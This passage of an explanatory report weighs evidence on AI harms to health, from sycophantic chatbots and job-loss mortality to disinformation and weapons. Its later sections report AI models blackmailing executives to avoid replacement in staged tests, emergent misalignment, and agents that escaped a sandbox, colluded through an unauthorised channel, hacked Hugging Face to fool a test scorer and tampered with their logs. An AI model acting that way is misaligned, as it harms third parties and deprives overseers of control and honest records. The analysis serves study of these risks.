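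The following month, *Revealing the downsides* (Armitage, 2025) warned GPs that this trait could be extremely dangerous in a mental health crisis, for example if a chatbot endorsed a patient's plan to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. Many users still liked GPT-4o, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. People may enjoy, and even demand, agreement that harms them, which makes it hard to define what they want from a chatbot.

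#### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. That gives:

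- Possible psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.
- Possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

These numbers are prevalences, meaning how many people in a population have a condition during some period. They don't show how many of those people would have been well without ChatGPT. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 3.8 million American adults, about 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022. If each of them was planning for five weeks of the year, about 0.15% of adults would have been doing so in any given week, the same share that OpenAI found. The 1.2 million could therefore consist largely of people who were already in danger. The match does not prove that ChatGPT is harmless, because the five weeks is an invented figure and many people who plan suicide would never tell a chatbot.

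To count harm, researchers would need to compare these people's risk with what it would have been without the chatbot. Suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million would attempt suicide within some period if they had never used ChatGPT. If talking to it raised that risk to 1.1%, there would be 1,200 more attempts, and if it persuaded some of them to call a helpline and the risk fell to 0.9%, there would be 1,200 fewer. The prevalence would be 1.2 million in both cases, so it can't show whether the chatbot raised or lowered the risk.

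The figures are also sensitive to detection errors. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the results significantly. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) add in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that company data cover only users, so relying on them is like studying the effects of smoking using only data on people who buy cigarettes.

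The chatbot's responses bear more directly on harm. On a set of conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI rated 91% of the answers from its updated GPT-5 as acceptable, compared with 77% from the previous version. It chose these conversations because they were hard, so it would be wrong to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million. But since the model improved this much in a few months, it was presumably giving many bad answers before.

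#### Trials, lawsuits and studies of patients

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot causes a change, but the existing ones leave out the people most at risk or study products unlike ChatGPT. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, their own therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, users with depression reported an average 51% fall in symptoms, a much greater improvement than in a control group waiting for access. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help when clinicians design it and staff monitor the conversations, but it is little evidence about a general-purpose product trained on users' ratings. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also tends to exaggerate its benefit, because people on the list get no attention.

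Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who used it for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial also couldn't show whether people would have been better off without it.

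Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because it shows that people reward the behaviour that misleads them. However, the harm it demonstrates is a longer quarrel, which is much less serious than psychosis.

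The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. A federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to keep people engaged. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over delusions.

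These cases are unusually informative because lawyers can read exactly what the chatbot wrote in the weeks before a death. In Raine's case, both sides' accounts of the chat logs could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous answers in between. But a settlement does not determine whether the chatbot caused the death, and even a verdict would concern only one person. Lawsuits cannot show how common such deaths are, or how many people decided against suicide after talking to a chatbot.

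Two studies from 2026 look at larger groups. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots, and found 38 patients, or about one in 1,400, whose use might have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because most psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because a patient who is becoming psychotic may bring a new delusion to a chatbot that didn't cause it. Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults and found that people who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than those who did not. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish whether the AI use or the depression came first.

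Parikh and colleagues raise the same problem in designing a study of teenagers, because those prone to depression may seek out chatbots for support. They would start with teenagers who have no diagnosis of depression, record their chatbot use for a year and see who becomes depressed. Even then, the company might update the chatbot during the study, so teenagers who started in January would not have used the same product as those who started in June.

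Sycophantic chatbots have probably worsened the mental health of some vulnerable people. The mechanism is well established, OpenAI acknowledged the fault, and clinicians and families have described cases that fit. It is not known whether chatbots have increased psychosis or suicide in the population as a whole, and they may have improved mental health on balance.

### Is this the fault that people fear in more capable systems?

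People who worry about superintelligence often present cases like these as early, mild forms of the same problem, and there is a good argument for this view. In each case, a developer chose a measurable substitute for what people wanted, and the harm occurred where the two diverged. Ordinary quality checks did not reveal the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the cost algorithm would have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. The GPT-4o update likewise did well in OpenAI's tests. More capability would not have solved the problem either, because a more accurate algorithm would still have predicted costs, and a chatbot that understands people better could flatter them more effectively.

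The case for a link between present harms and the risks from more advanced AI is strongest for sycophancy, because developers also rely on human approval to train and check their most advanced systems. A system that learns to seek approval can gain it by hiding whatever its overseers would dislike, and they are less likely to notice as the system becomes more capable. The experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which feedback made systems more convincing but no more correct, is an early example of the gap between approval and truth.

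The opposing view is that these systems share only the word "misaligned" with the ones people fear, which would pursue an objective over a long period, understand that humans object, and act to prevent humans from correcting them. The cost algorithm did none of this. It produced one number for each patient and could not respond if a hospital ignored it. GPT-4o gave agreeable answers but did nothing to stop OpenAI from withdrawing the update. The faults that lasted did so because people kept them: Facebook delayed its changes, health companies went on using cost as a target, and customers demanded GPT-4o back.

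The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different premises of the argument about AGI. Facebook's ranking and GPT-4o add to the evidence from hospitals that developers may give a system the wrong objective. But like the cost algorithm, they provide almost no evidence that such a system would escape human control.

But the cases weaken the common reassurance that developers would discover a bad objective before it could do much damage. The cost algorithm was in nationwide use before outside researchers found its fault. Facebook ran its test in the middle of a vaccination campaign, and OpenAI learned from the public how sycophantic its update was. OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing the update within days, but discovering a fault after release would be too late if people could no longer withdraw the system.

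## How could AI harm health through work, information and war?

AI can harm people who never use it by changing the conditions they live in. McCoy and colleagues say this could happen through the control and manipulation of people, autonomous weapons, and the loss of work. In each case, AI has to change something in society, and that change has to make people ill or kill them. Different researchers usually study these two steps, often in different countries and decades, so one step can have good evidence while the other has very little.

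### Job loss and death

Poor health makes people more likely to lose their jobs, so a high death rate among the unemployed doesn't prove that unemployment kills. A man who drinks heavily, for example, is more likely both to be dismissed and to die early. Economists therefore study workplace closures and mass layoffs, in which healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together.

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of workers in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Among men who had held their jobs for a long time, death rates in the year after losing their jobs were 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later these men's death rates were still 10% to 15% higher than expected.

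Countries with more generous welfare systems show the same pattern. Eliason and Storrie (2009), in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?*, studied every workplace that closed in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Men's mortality rose by 44% over the next four years, but not in the longer run, and women's overall mortality did not rise. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in both sexes in the short run. Hernnäs (2024), in *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline*, cites a Danish study in which mortality rose by almost 80% in the year of a closure and 34% in the year after. In the Netherlands, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that sudden closures caused six extra deaths per 1,000 older men within five years.

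Percentages like these can sound more alarming than they are, because few people of working age die in any year. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, followed 416,003 men aged 33 to 52 from 2003 to 2019. About 36 in every 1,000 died, or 2.2 a year. If 1,000 men like these lost their jobs and the Swedish increase applied to them, the number of extra deaths over four years would be:

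2.2 × 0.44 × 4 = 3.9

So about four in every 1,000 men who lost their jobs would die as a result. The risk to any one man is small, but if a million men lost their jobs, that would mean about 4,000 deaths.

Bratsberg and colleagues note that some researchers think the link with unemployment mainly reflects sick people losing work. Yu, Kezios and colleagues (2025), in *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, estimated about 19 extra deaths per 10,000 Americans per year after one layoff, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 36. Hernnäs also cites the economist Christopher Ruhm's finding that mortality in American states falls when unemployment rises, perhaps because people have more time to look after themselves. Both findings could be true, because a state's death rate includes everyone who kept their job, and a recession might improve their health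 while damaging the health of people who lost theirs.

The closure studies are good evidence that losing a long-held job raises men's risk of death for at least a few years. They are weaker evidence about women, and they mostly leave out people at the start of their careers. *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020) covers 3,494 employees of Chinese state enterprises, where mass layoffs followed a change in government policy. Job loss raised the death rate by 50% overall. The effect was largest in the youngest group reported separately, people who lost their jobs in their thirties, whose death rate was about two and a half times as high as it would otherwise have been. But everyone in the study already had a job, so it doesn't show what happens to people who can't find a first one.

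#### Deaths linked to automation

Firms close for many reasons, so studies of automation are more relevant to AI. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found in *Death by Robots?* that the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007 increased deaths among men and women aged 45 to 54. Robots can also affect the health of people who keep their jobs. Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) report in *Sick of Robots* that when Norwegian manufacturers introduced robots, workers' sick leave lasted about 1.7 days longer, and about five days longer among manual workers with routine tasks.

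Hernnäs compared Swedes whose occupations shrank by more than a quarter after 1985 with similar workers whose occupations did not. Workers in the shrinking occupations were more likely to die early, with an increase equal to 6% to 20% of the average death rate, depending on the method. On average, they lost a modest 2% to 5% of their earnings over 28 years, so lost income may explain only part of the harm. Hernnäs suggests that a former car worker might also feel less valued working in a shop. Money may have mattered more in Pennsylvania, where Sullivan and von Wachter suggested that lower and less stable earnings could account for an important part of the extra deaths, in *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2007), an earlier version of their paper.

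Bratsberg and colleagues scored Norwegian occupations by how routine they were, as a measure of how easily employers could automate them or move them abroad. By 2019, the death rate was 6.7% higher among men whose occupation scored one standard deviation above average, and 5.5% higher among women. The researchers then compared siblings of the same sex, which removes many differences in family background. The estimates hardly changed, although the one for women became too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the researchers instead used a score designed to predict which jobs machine learning would take over, the results for men were similar, but the link with women's mortality disappeared after adjustment for age and education. The findings on routine work may therefore be a poor guide to how AI will affect women's mortality.

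### AI's effect on employment

So far, AI seems to have slowed the hiring of young people more than it has put existing workers out of work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations where a language model could take over the largest share of the work.

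Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. Newspapers quote the 19%, but only about half of that gap is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth in other occupations. Employers reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs mainly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing those they already had.

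There are good reasons to suspect AI is partly responsible. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace human work rather than to assist it. But the gap shrinks after adjustment for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The researchers' summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. They describe the findings as patterns rather than proof of what AI caused.

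Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in US survey data and didn't find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when the effect should be easiest to see because new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job instead lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment.

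Other studies also found little effect. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers with the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady since ChatGPT appeared. The lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A RAND dissertation, *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), found that exposed occupations grew faster than others between 2005 and 2023, but nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT.

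The investment bank Goldman Sachs sees a small effect on jobs. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* reports the bank's estimate that AI lowers US payroll growth by a net 16,000 jobs a month, removing about 25,000 by replacing workers and adding 9,000 by making others more productive. The article also quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to eliminate less than 2% to 4% of jobs over the next five years.

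Interviews with employers suggest that American statistics would miss some job losses. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes interviews that economists at the AI company Anthropic held at 58 US firms. Only two firms had laid somebody off after automating a role, while two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors, and one financial company had let go well over a hundred data processors and programmers abroad. A count of workers on American payrolls would leave out these foreign contractors, who may have less support than an employee in Pennsylvania or Sweden. All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers, so they don't represent American business in general.

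#### Why the mortality studies cannot fill the gap

To estimate how many people AI kills through unemployment, we have to multiply the number of people who lose their jobs because of AI by the extra risk of death each of them faces. The closure studies measure only the extra risk, and they aren't evidence that AI causes job losses. Even if the Swedish estimate is exactly right, and losing a job raises men's mortality by 44% for four years, AI would cause no deaths this way if it put nobody out of work, and we can't estimate the deaths without knowing how many people lose their jobs because of it.

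The rate of 3.9 extra deaths per 1,000 over four years applies to middle-aged men who had been at the same firm for years, so it can't be reliably combined with Goldman Sachs's figure of 16,000 jobs lost a month. Doing so would give about 750 extra deaths over four years from a year's loss of 192,000 jobs, but many of those jobs are probably posts that employers never filled. A 23-year-old who spends longer looking for her first job might be less affected than a 50-year-old man who loses his only trade, or she might suffer for longer because her career starts badly. Studies of closures don't show which is more likely, because people like her never worked at the firms that closed.

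People who lost a job to AI most resemble the workers in the closure studies. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* summarises the bank's attempt to identify them among more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who lost jobs exposed to AI from 2025 onwards took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find new work, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. If longer unemployment does more damage to health, they may be at particular risk. But the survey had no question about whether AI was the reason for the layoff, so the bank inferred it from the person's occupation, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had eliminated the position.

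The large literature on AI as a danger to workers doesn't fill this gap either. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources and found that job loss and its effects on the labour market were the most frequently cited hazard. Only 40 of the 120 sources that discussed it were primary research. The review describes the science as in its infancy and based more often on associations than on research that identifies causes.

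Even if AI puts many people out of work, governments could reduce the number who die as a result, though the Swedish deaths suggest that a welfare state alone will not be enough. McCoy and colleagues complain, in a passage quoted by BMJ Group, that too few people are thinking about policies to "break the association between unemployment and ill health".

### Disinformation and persuasion

For AI disinformation to harm someone's health, a chatbot has to write it, and someone has to see it, believe it and act on it, for example by refusing chemotherapy. Researchers have tested the first of these steps most directly.

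Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, asked chatbots in September 2023 for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. The requests specified scientific-looking references, invented if necessary, and testimonials from doctors and patients. Some posts were to be for parents, young adults or elderly people, and others for people who had just learned that they had cancer. Each chatbot received 40 requests, with these results:

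| Chatbot | Posts written | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 40 | 38 minutes |
| Google's Bard (PaLM 2) | 37 | 23 minutes |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 36 | 51 minutes |
| Microsoft's Copilot (GPT-4) | 0 | – |
| Poe (Claude 2) | 0 | – |

Copilot and Claude 2 also refused when the researchers tried to trick them, for example by claiming that the posts were for a work of fiction. ChatGPT complied and Copilot refused even though both ran on GPT-4, so the difference must have come from the safeguards each company had put around the model.

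When Menz and colleagues repeated the test twelve weeks later, Claude 2 still refused, but Copilot now wrote disinformation. The three chatbots that had complied in September refused none of the repeated requests, even though the researchers had reported the problem to their developers, who never replied. The companies have since replaced all these models, so the results are little evidence of how often a current chatbot would refuse. They still show that a safeguard can disappear between versions of a product.

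The study also provides no evidence of an effect on health. Menz and colleagues call some passages persuasive, but they did not ask any readers whether they believed them or had stopped using sunscreen. To show why disinformation matters, they cite an estimate that more than 200,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States could have been avoided by September 2022 if people had followed public health recommendations. That estimate doesn't isolate the effect of disinformation, because people ignore health advice for many other reasons. It also can't include any effect of ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

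Chatbots clearly make text easier to produce. Someone who wants 37 different posts of false claims about cancer can get them in 23 minutes, in versions for parents and for cancer patients. Whether this leads to more illness depends on whether a shortage of text limited disinformation before. The Facebook research on vaccines suggests that it often didn't, because a single accurate but misleading newspaper story reached far more people than all the links that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Extra posts make no difference if nobody reads them. Tailored text might matter more in private conversation, where a chatbot can answer each objection as the reader raises it and doesn't need a large audience.

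McCoy and colleagues are concerned with politics as well as medical falsehoods. As evidence of manipulation, BMJ Group's summary cites AI's role in subverting elections in Kenya in 2013 and 2017, the United States in 2016 and France in 2017. It then suggests that deepfakes could cause a general breakdown in trust or drive social conflict, with effects on public health. This causal chain is much longer than the one for medical falsehoods, because it requires that AI changed how people voted or how far they trusted one another, that governments or citizens then behaved differently, and that more people fell ill as a result. All four elections took place before chatbots could write convincing articles, so they are examples of what companies and governments can do with personal data. Bad government damages health, but the summary does not estimate how much of that damage AI has caused.

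### Autonomous weapons

McCoy and colleagues use "autonomous weapon" to mean one that can locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. An example is a drone that soldiers send to a district with instructions to attack anyone who looks like an enemy fighter, leaving its software to decide who does. An unmanned drone is remotely controlled rather than autonomous if a pilot at a distant base watches its camera and decides whom to kill.

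Of the three routes to harm, war links AI to death most directly, because weapons are made to kill. It is uncertain how many of the people killed would otherwise have lived. BMJ Group warns in its summary that armies could mount AI weapons on small drones, produce them cheaply in large numbers and use them to kill "at an industrial scale". The summary does not include a count of people these weapons have already killed.

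Such a count would be difficult. A blast wound looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target, and some drones could operate either way. Investigators would need the weapon's records, which an army has good reason to keep secret. They would also need to estimate how many people would have died if the weapon had not been used. If an army uses autonomous drones on a village that it would otherwise have shelled, the drones kill people but may not increase the total number of deaths. They would increase it if they were cheap enough to let the army attack people it could not have reached before, or if they made leaders more willing to go to war because fewer of their own soldiers would die.

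### How much of this is misalignment?

Very little of the harm AI could do through work, information and war would come from misaligned AI. AI can cause unemployment, for example, by doing exactly what employers want.

The harm from disinformation and autonomous weapons comes mostly from misuse rather than misalignment. A chatbot that writes a false article about sunscreen may be breaking its developer's rules, but the harmful aim comes from the person who asked for the article. An autonomous weapon that kills the people its commander wanted dead is working as intended, and one that mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle has made an error. A weapon would be misaligned if, for example, its developers had rewarded it for the number of fighters it hit and it had learned to count almost anyone as a fighter.

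Misalignment helps explain how AI could do harm through information, because a feed that maximises engagement can spread falsehoods that neither the company nor its users wanted. It may also help explain harm to people who still have jobs. Suppose a warehouse sets the pace of packing with software trained to maximise parcels per hour. The owner wants fast packing without injured packers, but injuries don't affect the software's objective unless they reduce the number of parcels. Schulte and colleagues cite research in which workers under AI-based supervision were more likely to report accidents and injuries. They also cite a strong correlation (0.717) between businesses' use of AI and workplace accident rates across EU countries in 2021. That correlation is weak evidence, because countries differ in their industries and in how reliably employers report accidents. Neither finding shows whether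 the software had the wrong objective or the employer wanted people to work too fast.

If only misalignment counts, the case can't rely on the closure studies, which are the strongest health data on any of these routes. It can still include the ranking of online content, the harm from hospital algorithms and sycophantic chatbots, and possibly some injuries at work. The closure studies are still relevant to the broader claim that AI threatens public health. If AI does cause mass unemployment, they support helping people who lose their jobs, but they give no reason to expect that better control of an AI system's objectives would save those people's lives.

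## What evidence is there that advanced AI systems act against their developers' intentions?

There is now strong evidence that present AI systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to escape human control. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for example by running programs and searching the web) inside OpenAI broke into another company's computers and an Australian government website, although nobody had asked them to. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued for years that AI might do something like this, and researchers had already provoked staged versions of it in laboratories.

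### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than by writing a goal into it. If two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they earn the same scores, so training can't reliably pick out the one the developers intended. In the coin experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "collect the coin" and "go to the coin's original spot" worked equally well as goals until the researchers moved the coin.

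Suppose a hospital trains an agent to shorten its waiting list and rewards it whenever a name comes off. Treating a patient takes her name off the list, but so does writing to her old address and deleting her name when she doesn't reply. If booking operations is all the agent can do during training, one that has learned to help patients will look the same as one that has learned to remove names. The difference will appear once the hospital gives the agent access to the address records. Sycophancy arises in a similar way, from rewarding approval.

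This argument assumes that training gives a system something stable enough to call a goal. A system might instead learn a collection of habits suited to particular tasks, and could then misbehave in one setting without pursuing any goal in others. The argument also shows only that a system with the wrong goal can score well, so researchers have to find out by experiment how often this happens.

### Why many goals favour power

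People fear much worse from AI agents than wrongly deleted patient records because of the argument behind Armitage's warning that an AGI might resist shutdown. Nick Bostrom set it out in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some sub-goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". But a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has done so. The paper describes goals with a broad scope as a greater concern, since they would give a system reasons to keep its power for much longer.

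*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the thesis a mathematical form. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that in many environments the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead towards more power. A simplified example shows why. An agent can let its operator switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or it can stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the share of goals that favour staying on is:

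3 ÷ 4 = 75%

With 99 outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the share would be 99%. The agent doesn't have to fear death or enjoy power to avoid being turned off, since being off leaves it with fewer options.

However, developers try to train systems that accept shutdown rather than choosing goals at random, and if they succeed, it doesn't matter what most random goals would favour. The theorem also covers only agents that always find the best strategy, although later work has extended it to some that don't.

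Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems establish a thesis strong enough to support fears of existential catastrophe. The claim that some power helps with most goals is much weaker than the claim that most systems would take control from humanity to get it. A coffee robot that avoids its off switch for ten minutes is an example of the first claim but hardly suggests the second.

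*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important truth in the thesis that they will, but proves that options can't always be ranked by how useful the power they offer would be. If one option offers more money and another offers more computers, for example, some goals will favour the money and others the computers. The paper argues that the thesis predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would presumably help with almost any goal. The thesis may therefore apply better to a superintelligence, where nobody can test it, than to the systems researchers can study.

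### Tests in invented workplaces

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. It reported the results in *Agentic Misalignment*, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part. The models worked as agents in fictional companies, where they faced obstacles to their goals. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage.

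In the blackmail scenario, a model read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to emergency services. Most of the models did so at least some of the time.

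Anthropic designed these scenarios so that the model could pursue its goal only by doing harm. A real office assistant could usually argue with its manager or carry on working until someone replaced it. The 96% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an assistant will blackmail someone at work. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The tests do show that a model's refusal of a harmful request is poor evidence that it will avoid the same harm when nobody requests it and its own task is at risk.

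### Faults that spread

Researchers have also run experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. They train a finished model further on bad examples from a single field, such as wrong medical advice, and then ask it about something else.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in any of several fields made models broadly misaligned. Training on good advice in the same fields did not, so extra training alone was not the cause. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a developer who removed only the obvious errors from the training data might leave the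 more harmful ones in.

The effect may be harder to produce in a hospital than in a laboratory. When researchers trained models on text written by people instead of synthetic examples, the models became broadly misaligned only if the training had made them slightly incoherent or if they were already slightly misaligned. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on risky financial advice, encouragement of extreme sports or bad medical advice. Ordinary conversations made up half of the training data. Only one of the six, one of those trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 percentage points). Both medical models showed a negligible effect.

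A clinic that trained a chatbot on some faulty records among many good ones would therefore be unlikely to end up with one that recommends crime, though the chatbot could still give bad medical advice. The experiments matter more for the theory, because the researchers intended the wrong advice but not the counterfeiting. This supports the premise that developers can't fully predict what a system will learn from training.

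### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own programs on its servers before the company cut off their access on 13 July.

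OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

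The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. Many of them had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's makers had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers, so they cooperated on ways to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for answers to the test. On both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test, and harming it was not their aim. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to evade, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

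#### Misalignment or a mistake?

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they thought it would help the shared effort and they were generally inclined to help one another. The attack is therefore hard to dismiss as a mistake, and it appears to meet even Shah and colleagues' narrow definition of misalignment, in which a system must knowingly cause harm that its developer did not intend.

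Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those whose records the investigators examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, though a person who relied on the same record would still be misled.

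This behaviour fits the instrumental convergence thesis fairly well. The agents had a modest goal, and pursuing it gave them reasons to seek information, allies and access to other people's computers. The behaviour fits less well with the idea that each agent will protect itself, because some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own result so that the others could learn from them. But many of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have given up little.

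Of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. This doesn't show that most AI agents would do the same, because those 533 were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and agents usually found the channel while they were already looking for a way to cheat. At least one agent that found the channel refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

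#### How far the findings can be trusted

The incident happened under unusual conditions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable model used only for internal research was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Their assigned task was also to hack software, though not Hugging Face's. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) claims that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack.

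If that is true, a customer's chatbot is less likely to do the same thing, but OpenAI had weaker protection around a model that could do more damage. The company missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping from their tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since promised tighter controls on its research network and more monitoring of what agents write as they reason.

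The investigators were independent but worked within limits they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model, and they had so much material that they had to rely on other, often unreliable, AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

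### The Australian Medicare portal

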